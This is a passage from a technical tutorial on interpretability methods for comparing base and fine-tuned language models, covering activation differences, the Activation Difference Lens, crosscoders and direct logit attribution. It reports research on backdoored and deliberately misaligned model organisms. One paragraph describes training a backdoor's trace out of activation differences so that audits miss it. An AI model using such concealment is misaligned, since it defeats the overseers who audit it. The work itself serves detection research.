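A large divergence in a head's attention pattern does not guarantee a large change in its output. If the first and third tokens have nearly the same value vector, moving attention from one to the other changes the output very little. Fine-tuning can also change $W_V$ or $W_O$, which can change the head's output without changing the pattern. It is therefore best to report the pattern divergence alongside the relative norm of $\Delta a_{\ell,h}$, the change in the head's output.

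### Depth and the first tokens

The raw norm of the activation difference usually rises with depth, partly because the residual stream itself grows. Each layer adds a vector to the stream, and if these vectors are unrelated and equally long, the stream is about four times as long after sixteen layers as after one. It can grow faster than this because each layer reads a normalised stream, so a later layer must write a longer vector to have the same influence. If the difference is 5% of the stream's length at every layer, and that length is 20 in an early layer and 200 in a late one, the raw difference rises from 1 to 10.

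The difference also accumulates, because a change written in layer 3 usually stays in the stream and affects every later layer. A plot of raw norms that peaks in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed the last layers. One can instead measure the change in what each layer adds, $\Delta a_{\ell,h}$ and $\Delta m_\ell$, relative to the base component's output. Causal tests are needed to determine whether the layers that change most also matter most for a behaviour.

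The residual stream also often has an exceptionally large norm at the first tokens, where unused attention collects. If the norm is 1,000 there and 50 elsewhere, a 1% change at the first token has a norm of 10, while a 10% change elsewhere has a norm of 5. For this reason, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) leave out the first three tokens when they calculate a typical activation norm in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

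### The mean difference and the mean size

One can average $\Delta x$ over many texts and then take the norm, or take the norm for each text and then average. The results can differ greatly. If $\Delta x$ is (1, 0) on half the texts and (−1, 0) on the other half, the norm of the mean is 0 but the mean norm is 1.

With squared norms, the relation is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 = \lVert\mathbb{E}\,\Delta x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\Delta x - \mathbb{E}\,\Delta x\rVert^2 .$$

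The left side measures how much the activations change on an average text. The first term on the right measures how far fine-tuning shifts the activations in the same direction on all texts, and the last measures what varies between texts. For example, a constant shift of length 3 and a varying part of typical length 4 give a mean squared norm of 25, of which the constant shift accounts for 36%. In an average over 10,000 independent texts, the varying part shrinks by a factor of 100, to about 0.04, while the shift stays at 3. Averaging is therefore a sensitive way to find a constant shift, even one that is small on any single text.

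A single mean activation difference between the two models is a poor way to find a behaviour that depends on the prompt. To look for sycophancy, for example, one could take the mean difference on prompts with a false claim and subtract the mean difference on matched prompts with a true one. This cancels whatever fine-tuning adds to the activations on every text and leaves what is specific to the false claims.

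### A component's own change and the change it inherits

A head's output can change because fine-tuning altered the head or because earlier layers now give it a different input. To separate these causes, one can save the head's input in each model and run both versions of the head on both inputs, which gives four outputs.

In a simple example, a component multiplies its input by one weight. Fine-tuning raises the weight from 2 to 3, and changes in earlier layers raise the input from 1 to 2.

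| | Base input, 1 | Fine-tuned input, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base weight, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned weight, 3 | 3 | 6 |

The output rises from 2 to 6, a change of 4. If we substitute the new weight first, the output goes from 2 to 3 and then to 6, so the weight accounts for 1 and the input for 3. If we substitute the new input first, the output goes from 2 to 4 and then to 6, and each accounts for 2. Neither order is more correct. The weight alone adds 1, the input alone adds 2, and the remaining 1 appears only when both change.

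The same happens with vectors and nonlinear components. Writing $c^B$ and $c^F$ for the two versions of a component and $x^B$ and $x^F$ for their inputs,

$$c^F(x^F) - c^B(x^B) = \underbrace{c^F(x^B) - c^B(x^B)}_{\text{own}} + \underbrace{c^B(x^F) - c^B(x^B)}_{\text{inherited}} + \text{interaction}.$$

Some studies average the two orders, which gives 1.5 and 2.5 in the example. This makes the numbers add up but hides how much the results depend on the order. The order hardly matters when the interaction is small, and reporting the interaction separately requires no new measurements because all four outputs are already available.

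The split also depends on where the component begins. In the previous section's formula for a writer, only the last matrix counts as the component, so a change in $W_V$ belongs to the inherited part. If the component is the whole head, the same change belongs to the head's own part. The saved input must then include the streams at all earlier positions, because the head reads from them.

A head whose matrices did not change in fine-tuning, such as the layer-20 head in the first section's example, provides a useful check. If the gains of the layer's input norm are also unchanged, the head's own part and the interaction must both be exactly zero, and a nonzero value in either means there is a bug.

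When the results are vectors, the norms of the parts do not add up to the norm of the total, and the parts may cancel. One can instead take the dot product of each part with the total change $\Delta c$ and divide by $\lVert\Delta c\rVert^2$, so the share of the "own" part is $(\text{own}\cdot\Delta c)/\lVert\Delta c\rVert^2$. These shares sum to one, though some may be negative.

### The Activation Difference Lens

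Minder and colleagues use the mean difference to find out what a model was trained on without seeing the training data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), has five steps:

1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 texts from an ordinary pre-training corpus.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the base model's stream from the fine-tuned model's and average over the texts. This gives one vector $\bar\delta_t$ for each of the five positions.
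3. Apply the logit lens to each vector and keep the 20 highest-ranked tokens.
4. Decode each vector again with Patchscope, which uses the model's own later layers.
5. Add each vector to the fine-tuned model's stream while it answers unrelated prompts, and read the answers.

Since later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text. A mean difference $\bar\delta_t$ has a definite sign, unlike a singular vector of the weights, so there is no need to decode $-\bar\delta_t$ as well.

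Patchscope, a technique from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, addresses the logit lens's weakness in middle layers. The method gives the fine-tuned model a short prompt that repeats each item after an arrow, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", and ends with a question mark. At the middle layer, it replaces the vector at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_t$. The pattern encourages the model to name what the inserted vector represents, and the model's next-token probabilities are the readout.

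The words in the prompt can leak into the answer, so Minder and colleagues use three prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. They first rescale $\bar\delta_t$ to the length of a typical activation, then try 30 multiples of it between 0.5 and 200. A language model picks the multiple whose tokens form the most coherent set. This choice could favour vectors that merely look meaningful, so it is important that they also decoded each model's average activations for comparison.

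The steering step adds $\alpha\bar\delta_t$ at every position as the model generates text. A search finds the largest $\alpha$ at which another language model still judges the text coherent. One of the 20 test prompts asks for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. When steered, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to this prompt with advice about high-growth stocks.

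### Results on 33 model organisms

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six were trained on harmful advice that made them misbehave more widely. Another six were trained to play a game in which they hide a secret word. The last was trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

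At the best position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and type of training. The logit lens showed the same pattern less strongly. For the cat model, the Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data consisted of numbers and the texts had nothing to do with animals.

ADL's usefulness was measured by giving its results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asking the agent to describe the training objective. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Agents without ADL received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5.

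| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ADL and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| ADL and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No ADL and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is a modest success. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it requires identifying only the topic, while higher grades require some of the facts. ADL therefore usually finds the subject of the training and only sometimes its content. The ratio at the higher grade appears very large but is very uncertain, because 1% of 33 models is less than one model, so that figure probably counts single runs. The gain at grade 2 rests on far more cases. Repeating the test with the weaker GPT-5 Chat gave an even larger gap, 97% against 12%, which suggests that the tokens take little skill to interpret.

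Blasi Núñez and colleagues translate activation differences into sentences using natural language autoencoders. In these, one model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The pair is trained to rebuild accurately, using only single activations of the original model. When given differences instead, the describing model still named the secret word for most of the word-game models. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, where the activations don't depend on what the user asks. On models trained on harmful advice, the method beat a baseline that uses only the outputs, but did not match the best existing diffing methods.

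There is some evidence that the descriptions reflect the subtraction. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". At the word's own position, 80 to 87% of descriptions named the expected fourth word, and they almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

### What the ablations found

Minder and colleagues varied most parts of the method. The trace remained readable up to position 128, the furthest they tested, but usually weakened at later positions. Deeper layers gave more relevant tokens, and the last layer gave the most, which fits Kocher and colleagues' finding that logits alone carry such traces. Steering worked best from the middle layer. Most of the models were trained with LoRA, but full fine-tuning produced a slightly stronger trace, so the trace does not seem to be a side effect of low rank.

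Another comparison was between the fine-tuned chat models and the original base models, which had no chat training. This makes the total difference much larger, but the agent's grades hardly changed on the ten models tested. The last, narrow stage of training was still the easiest part to read.

Another experiment tested whether the shift does anything. On each token, it removed the fine-tuned model's change along the direction $\bar\delta$ and left everything else alone:

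$$\tilde x^F = x^F + P\,(x^B - x^F), \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}.$$

In all three models tested, this made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training documents. It also improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions on ordinary web text, so the shift had been making those predictions worse. Gemma 3 1B's predictions on web text became slightly worse, but about as much as they did with directions between randomly chosen activations. Such random directions had almost no effect on the other two models.

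The model probably overfits to the subject of its training documents. If they are all about cakes, it can reduce its loss by representing "cake" all the time, and nothing in the training data penalises it for doing so on other texts. Mixing in ordinary text adds that penalty. Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents and mixed in up to 80,000 web texts. Even 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent reached an average grade above 2.

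In some models, mixing also weakened the false beliefs. Mixing in only 4,000 web texts removed the trace from Llama 3.2 1B, but it also weakened the model's belief in the false facts. The models trained on harmful advice are better evidence that the trace can shrink while the behaviour remains. Mixing in ordinary chats reduced their trace but only slightly changed how often they gave misaligned answers.

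### Large differences on unrelated text

A readable difference on unrelated text is therefore mainly a sign of narrow training. It indicates what the training examples had in common, which may not be the behaviour someone wants to explain. A control model trained on correct baking advice would probably show "cake" as clearly as one trained on false advice.

The absence of a readable trace is harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues applied the method to three ordinary pairs of base and chat models and found no clear trace of chat training, except at one position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader accepted seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". But chat training covers thousands of subjects and has no obvious vocabulary, so a test that counts relevant tokens may miss a constant shift. Minder and colleagues also lacked the original training data and used another chat dataset instead.

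Three vision-language models fell between these extremes. Their developers had adapted them to biomedical, food or satellite images, using training examples that varied more than the synthetic documents. The trace was almost absent, but an agent with only the ADL results still described the training better than one with 50 prompts and no ADL. The first agent's advantage disappeared when it was also allowed five prompts, apparently because it couldn't send images and lost track of what it had already found.

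Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can also train its trace out of the activation differences. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained versions of their backdoored models with a penalty for moving away from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the words that reveal the backdoor far down ADL's lists but left readouts from the weights mostly unaffected. Decoding the activation differences with a Jacobian lens did not recover those words. Reordering the hidden units, by contrast, hid the backdoor from the weight-based readouts but not from ADL.

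### PCA and learned dictionaries

The mean difference is one vector per position, so it cannot separate changes that occur on different texts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which $\Delta x$ varies most, and it needs little compute and no training. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean, which is the shift that ADL interprets, so the two methods complement each other. But its components must be orthogonal, while the directions the model uses for concepts need not be, and one component often mixes several changes. A change that occurs on only a few texts contributes little variance and may not appear among the leading components.

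A sparse autoencoder can find more directions than the stream has dimensions. It learns a dictionary of vectors $d_k$ and approximates each difference as

$$\Delta x \approx b + \sum_k f_k\,d_k,$$

where only a few of the strengths $f_k$ are non-zero on any token. The fixed vector $b$ can absorb a constant shift, and the dictionary vectors can then represent changes that depend on the text. To interpret one, a researcher reads the texts on which its strength is highest. In the refusal example from the section on prompts, the chat model wrote "you" where the base model expected a quotation mark. Adding a single vector from such a dictionary to the base model's middle layer raised the probability of "you" to 0.9 and halved the KL divergence between the models.

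A dictionary of differences leaves out what the models share. It can show that a direction became more active, but it does not directly show whether the base model already used the concept it represents elsewhere. Crosscoders address this by giving each feature a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the base model, the feature appears to be new.

This appearance can come from how the crosscoder was trained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a shared feature helps to reconstruct two models, so it contributes twice as much to the training objective as a comparable feature exclusive to one model. The crosscoder therefore learns an exclusive feature mainly when that feature is active more often. According to the survey, exclusive features are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many respond to several unrelated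 things. The crosscoder may not learn a separate feature for a subtle change that affects few texts.

The usual penalty on feature strengths, which grows with the length of a feature's vector in each model, causes a different error. If a concept is somewhat weaker in the base model, setting its base vector to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, and the concept then looks new. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model, without increasing the penalty. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features removes much of this incentive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes another variant, designed for narrow fine-tunes.

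One can check a supposedly new feature without retraining. For each model, one finds the multiple of the feature's fine-tuned vector that best fits that model's activations on the tokens where the feature is active. If the base model's multiple is near zero, the feature is probably specific to the fine-tuned model. If it is 0.8 times the fine-tuned model's multiple, the base model already had the concept, and fine-tuning only made it somewhat stronger.

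## Direct logit attribution in one model

An activation difference can be large along directions to which the unembedding gives little or no weight, so its size does not show whether it affects the next token. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures how much each component's output adds to a logit or logit difference. It works on one model at a time, so comparing two checkpoints means running it on each. The idea comes from Elhage and colleagues, who wrote the logits of small attention-only transformers as a sum with one term for each path from input to output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, then used it to study how individual heads of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, complete an ordinary English sentence.

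### From the sum to contributions

The final stream $x_L$, at the position that predicts the next token, is the sum of the outputs $c$ of all components. With RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t = u_t\cdot\frac{g\odot x_L}{s(x_L)} = \frac{(g\odot u_t)\cdot x_L}{s(x_L)}.$$

The gains $g$ multiply entry by entry, so they can multiply the token's row $u_t$ instead of the stream. Folding them into the unembedding in this way gives a new row $\tilde u_t = g\odot u_t$ for each token. The contribution of a component is then

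$$\kappa_c = \frac{\tilde u_t\cdot c}{s}, \qquad \sum_c \kappa_c = z_t .$$

For the logit difference between tokens A and B, $\tilde u_A - \tilde u_B$ takes the place of $\tilde u_t$.

The divisor $s$ depends on all the components together, so the norm does not treat them separately. DLA avoids this problem by freezing the scale, which means recording $s$ at the position of interest during a run of the model and treating it as a constant for every component. The contributions then add up exactly to the logit the model produced.

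Leaving out the gains can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose the difference between two tokens' rows is (1, −1), the gains are (1, 3), and a component writes (2, 1). Without the gains the dot product is 2 − 1 = 1, and with them it is 2 − 3 = −1.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream's entries before dividing. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each component's mean can be subtracted from it separately. Subtracting the mean of $\tilde u_A - \tilde u_B$ from that direction instead gives the same result with a single subtraction. A component that adds the same number to every entry of the stream therefore contributes nothing.

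Biases need their own rows in the list. The final LayerNorm's bias $b$ contributes $(u_A-u_B)\cdot b$, without division by $s$, which is the same on every text. An unembedding bias also contributes a constant. An attention output bias belongs to no head, so it also needs a row, but an MLP's output bias is already part of $m_\ell$. Some newer models, including OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, apply an extra norm to the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the stream. For these models, one must also freeze the extra norm's scale and multiply each head's output by the norm's gains.

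### A worked example

In this example, a small base model has a two-dimensional residual stream, one layer, two heads and an RMSNorm whose gains are all 1. The unembedding row is (1, 0) for the token "Yes" and (0, 1) for "No", so the token-difference direction is (1, −1). On one prompt, the components write the vectors in the table to the stream. These vectors add up to (4, 4), so the RMSNorm scale is $\sqrt{(16+16)/2} = 4$.

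| Component | Output | Dot product with (1, −1) | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Head 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.25 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | −1 | −0.25 |
| Total | (4, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The contributions should sum to the model's own logit difference. In the example, the normalised stream is (1, 1), so both logits are 1 and their difference is 0, as in the table. In a real model, one compares the sum with the logit difference from an ordinary forward pass on every prompt, and the two should agree up to rounding error. If they differ by the same amount on all prompts, a bias is probably missing. If they differ by a factor, the scale may come from the wrong position. Gemma 2 caps its final logits with a nonlinear function, so the comparison has to use the logits before the cap.

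Head 1 contributes exactly as much towards "Yes" as head 2 and the MLP together contribute towards "No", so the total is zero and the contributions can't be expressed as percentages of it. Large contributions also cancel in real models. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split the logit among single MLP units and single channels of attention heads in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token typically added up to seven times the net contribution. For example, a net of 10 would come from contributions of +80 and −70.

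Cancellation also affects any count of how many components matter. In this example, covering 90% of the absolute total means collecting 135 out of 150, while covering 90% of the net means collecting only 9. Oskin found that thousands of units and channels were behind one prediction by the first method, and only 53 by the second in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The second count is small partly because its target is low, as 9 is only 11% of the +80 in the example. A separate experiment is better evidence that a few components can be enough. When Oskin set all but eight units or channels at that position to zero, the model still made the same prediction, whereas keeping eight random ones never preserved the prediction in 115 cases.

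### Layers, heads and source tokens

Contributions are additive, so they can be grouped in any way. A layer's contribution is the sum over its heads and its MLP, and an MLP's contribution is the sum over its hidden units, plus its output bias. Applying the logit lens after each layer and subtracting successive readings gives similar but not identical numbers, because the lens uses a different scale at each layer.

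A head's output is itself a sum over the tokens it attends to. In the notation of the first section, the contribution of source token $j$ through one head at position $i$ is

$$\kappa_{h,j} = \frac{A_{ij}\,(\tilde u_A-\tilde u_B)\cdot W_O W_V \tilde x_j}{s}.$$

Suppose head 1 in the example gives 80% of its attention to the first token of the prompt and 20% to "Sydney". Before weighting by attention, the first token gives the vector (0.25, −0.25) and "Sydney" gives (9, 1). The weighted vectors are (0.2, −0.2) and (1.8, 0.2), which add up to (2, 0) and contribute 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. "Sydney" therefore accounts for four fifths of the head's contribution, though it receives only one fifth of the attention. Someone looking only at the attention pattern would have wrongly attributed most of the contribution to the first token.

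Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, use this split on prompts where the user's instruction contradicts the system prompt, such as when the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French. For each head, they add up the contributions of each instruction's tokens to the first token of the answer. Where the user's instruction contributes more, they scale up the head's value vectors for the system prompt's instruction and scale down those for the user's. In one test, this change raised the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5%. This makes the split useful in practice, although the same change in other heads might also have helped.

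Zeng and colleagues leave the final norm out of their derivation. Omitting the norm's divisor doesn't affect their comparison of two instructions within one head, because the divisor is the same for both, but omitting the gains could.

### Choosing the comparison token

If a component raises every logit by 3, the probabilities stay the same, but an attribution of a single logit would still list the component at +3. The 3 cancels in a logit difference. Oskin instead removes it by subtracting the average row of the unembedding from the token's row. This compares the token's logit with the average logit over the whole vocabulary, and most of the vocabulary is implausible in any given sentence.

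Wang and colleagues studied sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The researchers subtracted the logit of "John" from that of "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the mean difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The correct name had a mean probability of only 49%, because the model also assigned probability to words that are not names. A head that promotes names in general raises both logits, so its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The attribution therefore explains why the model predicts Mary rather than John, but not why it predicts a name.

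The choice of the second token can change which components appear important. Suppose the example model has a third token, "Perhaps", with the row (1, 0.5). On the same prompt its logit is 1.5.

| Component | "Yes" alone | "Yes" minus "No" | "Yes" minus "Perhaps" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Head 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| MLP | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
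| Total | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The MLP raises the logit of "Yes", but it raises the other two logits more, so it contributes negatively to both logit differences. Head 1 favours "Yes" over "No" more than any other component does, but it does not favour "Yes" over "Perhaps". All three columns match the model's actual logits. It is best to choose the pair of tokens from the model's outputs before looking at attributions, since otherwise one can pick whichever token makes a favourite head stand out.

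When comparing one pair of tokens is too narrow, a component's output can be compared with many tokens at once. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined acronyms whose third letter GPT-2 small predicted wrongly. Attribution along a logit difference identified head 10.10 (layer 10, head 10) as the main source of the errors. The paper then projected that head's output onto the directions of the capital letters to show which letters the head promotes and which it suppresses.

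Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, did something similar with a small transformer trained on Sudoku, where each of 729 tokens places one digit in one cell. Some middle-layer heads attend to a single row, column or box. Their outputs lower the logits of digits already there and raise those of missing digits. An attribution for one pair of tokens would have shown only part of this rule.

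### What the frozen scale leaves out

The contributions add up to the logit difference the model produced, but they do not exactly predict the effect of changing a component's output, because that would also change the scale. In the example, removing head 1 while keeping the other outputs the same would leave the stream at (2, 4). The scale would fall from 4 to 3.16 and the logit difference would be −0.63, whereas subtracting the head's contribution of 0.5 from the total gives −0.5.

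For small changes there is an exact correction. The Jacobian of the final norm describes how its output responds to a small change in its input. Applying it to a component gives

$$\kappa_c - z\,\frac{x_L\cdot c}{\lVert x_L\rVert^2},$$

where $z$ is the total logit difference. (This ignores the tiny constant $\epsilon$.) The fraction is the share of the final stream that the component supplies along the stream's own direction. If $z$ is 3 and the component supplies 10% of the stream, the correction is −0.3, so a contribution of 0.2 becomes −0.1. A larger output from this component would increase the scale and shrink everyone's contribution, which would outweigh its own push towards token A.

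These corrected values always add up to zero, because doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised stream unchanged. They therefore cannot replace the contributions for dividing up the logit difference, but they are suitable for estimating the effect of a small change.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, derive the Jacobian version but replace the Jacobian with the identity matrix in their scores. They argue that with RMSNorm this rescales all scores by roughly the same factor, though they do not test this step separately. The formula above supports their argument for most single heads, because each supplies only a small share of the stream. It does not justify ignoring the gains, which differ between dimensions and can change the ranking of heads. Wang and colleagues also used unscaled dot products in one analysis and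 report that more complicated treatments of the norm gave similar results.

### When a later layer erases a contribution

A component can write something into the residual stream that a later component removes. Elhage and colleagues suspected this from the weights of some neurons and heads, and suggested that the removal frees space for other information. Direct logit attribution lists the two components separately, each with a large contribution.

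In the worked example, suppose head 1 wrote (5, 0) instead of (2, 0) and the MLP removed the extra amount by writing (−2, 2) instead of (1, 2). The final stream would still be (4, 4), but head 1's contribution would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 and the MLP's would fall from −0.25 to −1. The total would still match the model's logit difference, so checking the sum cannot detect erasure.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ is still present in a later stream $a$ with the projection ratio

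$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to head 2's output and together removed about 91% of it. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 2's output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads had been reading that output and writing its negative.

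Janiak and colleagues measured the heads' contributions to the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens at every position in 30 texts. The contributions of the early head and the erasing heads had a correlation of −0.70. On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

They also built four prompts on which the early head seemed to help with the answer. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model gave "bottom" a higher logit than "top". In 300 trials, the head's contribution stayed the same when its input came from unrelated text, so the head was writing in a direction that happened to favour "bottom" whatever the text. Four other heads with high contributions lost much of them in the same test.

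Averaging over prompts with different correct answers is a useful precaution, because a constant push towards one token then tends to cancel out. One can also check a large contribution from an early layer by tracking its projection ratio through the later layers. If a later component removes it, the two contributions are best interpreted together. Janiak and colleagues also recommend activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with one from another run and measures the effect on the output.

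Janiak and colleagues examined one head in one small model in detail, so their numbers may not apply elsewhere. Oskin offers some broader support from a 12-layer model, where vectors written before the second layer kept only about a tenth of their direction at the output, while those written in the last third of the layers kept up to eight tenths. But a negative contribution is not by itself a sign of erasure. Wang and colleagues found two late heads that consistently wrote against the correct name, and they speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

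### Heads that work through later layers

DLA covers only the direct path from a component to the unembedding. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads, but only a few in the last layers have a large direct effect on the choice between the names. Three of these, the name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Earlier heads change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John", but write little that directly favours either name. DLA therefore attributes the choice to the name movers, although other heads largely determine it.

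At the second "John", other heads in the circuit detect that the name has already occurred. They write to the stream at that position, so the sum for the last position does not include their outputs. Wang and colleagues found these indirect effects with path patching, in which they replaced a head's output with one from a different sentence, but only along the path to a chosen later component. They started from the logits and worked backwards through the layers. A DLA ranking can serve as the starting point for this kind of search.

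Multiplying each output by a matrix that approximates the later layers includes some of the missing effects. The tuned lens has a learned map for each layer, and using it changes the score to $\tilde u\cdot A_\ell\,c$ (up to scaling), where $A_\ell$ is the map's matrix. Gema and colleagues argue that this can account for how later attention layers mix and redirect an output, but not for nonlinear steps in the MLPs. The claim about attention holds only if the attention patterns stay fixed. The heads that lower the attention to "John" change a pattern, which is also a nonlinear step.

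The tuned lens can also give a high score to a direction that only correlates with the right answer, because it learns to predict the final output from the whole residual stream. The Jacobian lens's matrix would avoid this because it is computed from derivatives, but it is averaged over many texts and may miss an effect specific to one prompt. With either matrix, the scores no longer add up to the logit difference, because an early head's effect through a later head may be counted for both heads.

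Gema and colleagues tested whether direct contributions identify heads that matter. They hid a short statement in a long text and asked a question that required understanding the statement rather than matching its words. They scored each head by its direct contribution to the correct answer from the statement's tokens, minus its average contribution from equally long stretches elsewhere in the text. They then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their queries with an average vector.

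In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the heads chosen by the best earlier method reduced it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference. Disabling heads that write towards the answer mainly from outside the statement caused almost no loss, so removing heads that write towards the answer does not always lower the score much.

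Scoring heads by what they write worked better than scoring them by attention weights alone in some models but not others. Gema and colleagues tested both methods by disabling the heads with the top scores, so a lower ROUGE-L means a better selection. In Qwen3-8B, disabling 50 heads selected by attention weights left ROUGE-L at 0.148, and selecting them by direct contributions lowered it further. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads left ROUGE-L at 0.118 with attention weights and 0.369 with direct contributions.

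Correcting the Gemma scores with a tuned lens closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but the first few heads picked using the corrected scores were worse choices than those picked using the uncorrected ones. The highest scores stayed in layers 35 to 60, and only two new heads appeared, both in layer 11. The concentration in late layers is therefore probably not just a result of ignoring indirect paths, at least in this model.

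Gema and colleagues also measured each head's causal effect individually, by copying its activation from a run with the statement into one without the statement. The ten heads with the largest effects included only two of the ten highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Both overlaps are well above chance, because each model has many hundreds of heads, but far too low for one ranking to replace the other.

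In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first attention layer had high scores but no comparable causal effect. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may compensate when only one changes. The scoring formula also omits Gemma 3's extra norm after each attention layer, which could distort comparisons between layers. So a high direct contribution is a good reason to include a head in a group for causal testing, but weak evidence that the answer depends on that head alone.

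## Comparing logit attributions between two checkpoints

Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives a contribution for every component of one model on one prompt. Two checkpoints of one architecture have the same components, so one can subtract the base model's contributions from the fine-tuned model's. Let $w = \tilde u_A - \tilde u_B$ be the difference between the unembedding rows of tokens A and B, with the gains of the final norm folded in. The change in a component's contribution is

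$$\Delta\kappa_c = \frac{w^F\cdot c^F}{s^F} - \frac{w^B\cdot c^B}{s^B}.$$

The changes in all components' contributions add up to the change in the logit difference. If fine-tuning raised the logit of "Yes" minus that of "No" by 3, the changes in the contributions of the embedding, the heads and the MLPs add up to 3.

### The procedure

1. Give both models the same tokens, and choose one position and one pair of tokens.
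2. Run DLA on each model and check that the contributions add up to that model's own logit difference.
3. Subtract the base model's contributions from the fine-tuned model's, first by layer and then by head.
4. Average the changes over many prompts and calculate an interval for each average.
5. Repeat the comparison on near-miss prompts and with a control fine-tune.

The check in step 2 has to come before the subtraction. If the code leaves out a constant that is the same in both models, both lists are wrong by the same amount and the changes still add up correctly.

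Starting with layers keeps the list short, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads but only 64 attention and MLP layers. It also avoids focusing on heads too early when the MLPs matter more. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in models' mathematics, reports that the strongest MLP layer in Llama and Qwen contributed two to seven times as much as the strongest head. The study also checked in every case that the heads' contributions add up to the contribution of their attention layer, which is worth doing in both checkpoints. But changes of +0.6 and −0.6 in two heads cancel out in the layer's total, so the heads are worth checking even in a layer with no net change.

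Because both models read the same prompts, each prompt gives one change per component, and the confidence interval for a component's mean change should be computed from these paired changes. Suppose a head's contribution has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts in each model, and the two models' contributions have a correlation of 0.9. The change then has a standard deviation of 0.89, and 100 prompts give a 95% interval of ±0.18. If each model read a different set of 100 prompts, the interval would be ±0.55, and narrowing it to ±0.18 would take ten times as many prompts.

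Prompts built from the same template are not independent, so if 100 prompts come from five templates, it is better to resample whole templates when calculating the interval. Some templates should also reverse the wording so that agreeing with the user means answering "No", as when the user asks "Am I wrong?" A head that only promotes "Yes" will favor disagreeing with the user on these prompts.

With 1,024 heads, about 50 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no head had changed. In practice, nearly every head changes slightly in fine-tuning, so a nonzero change is not very informative. The near misses and the control show which changes are specific to the behaviour. Because the components' contributions sum to the logit difference, the calculation that gave 2.5 for the whole difference in the section on prompts also works for each component. The invented values below divide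 the shifts from that example among one head, one MLP layer and everything else.

| Component | Fine-tuned, false claim | Fine-tuned, true claim | Control, false claim | Control, true claim | Specific change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One head | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 |
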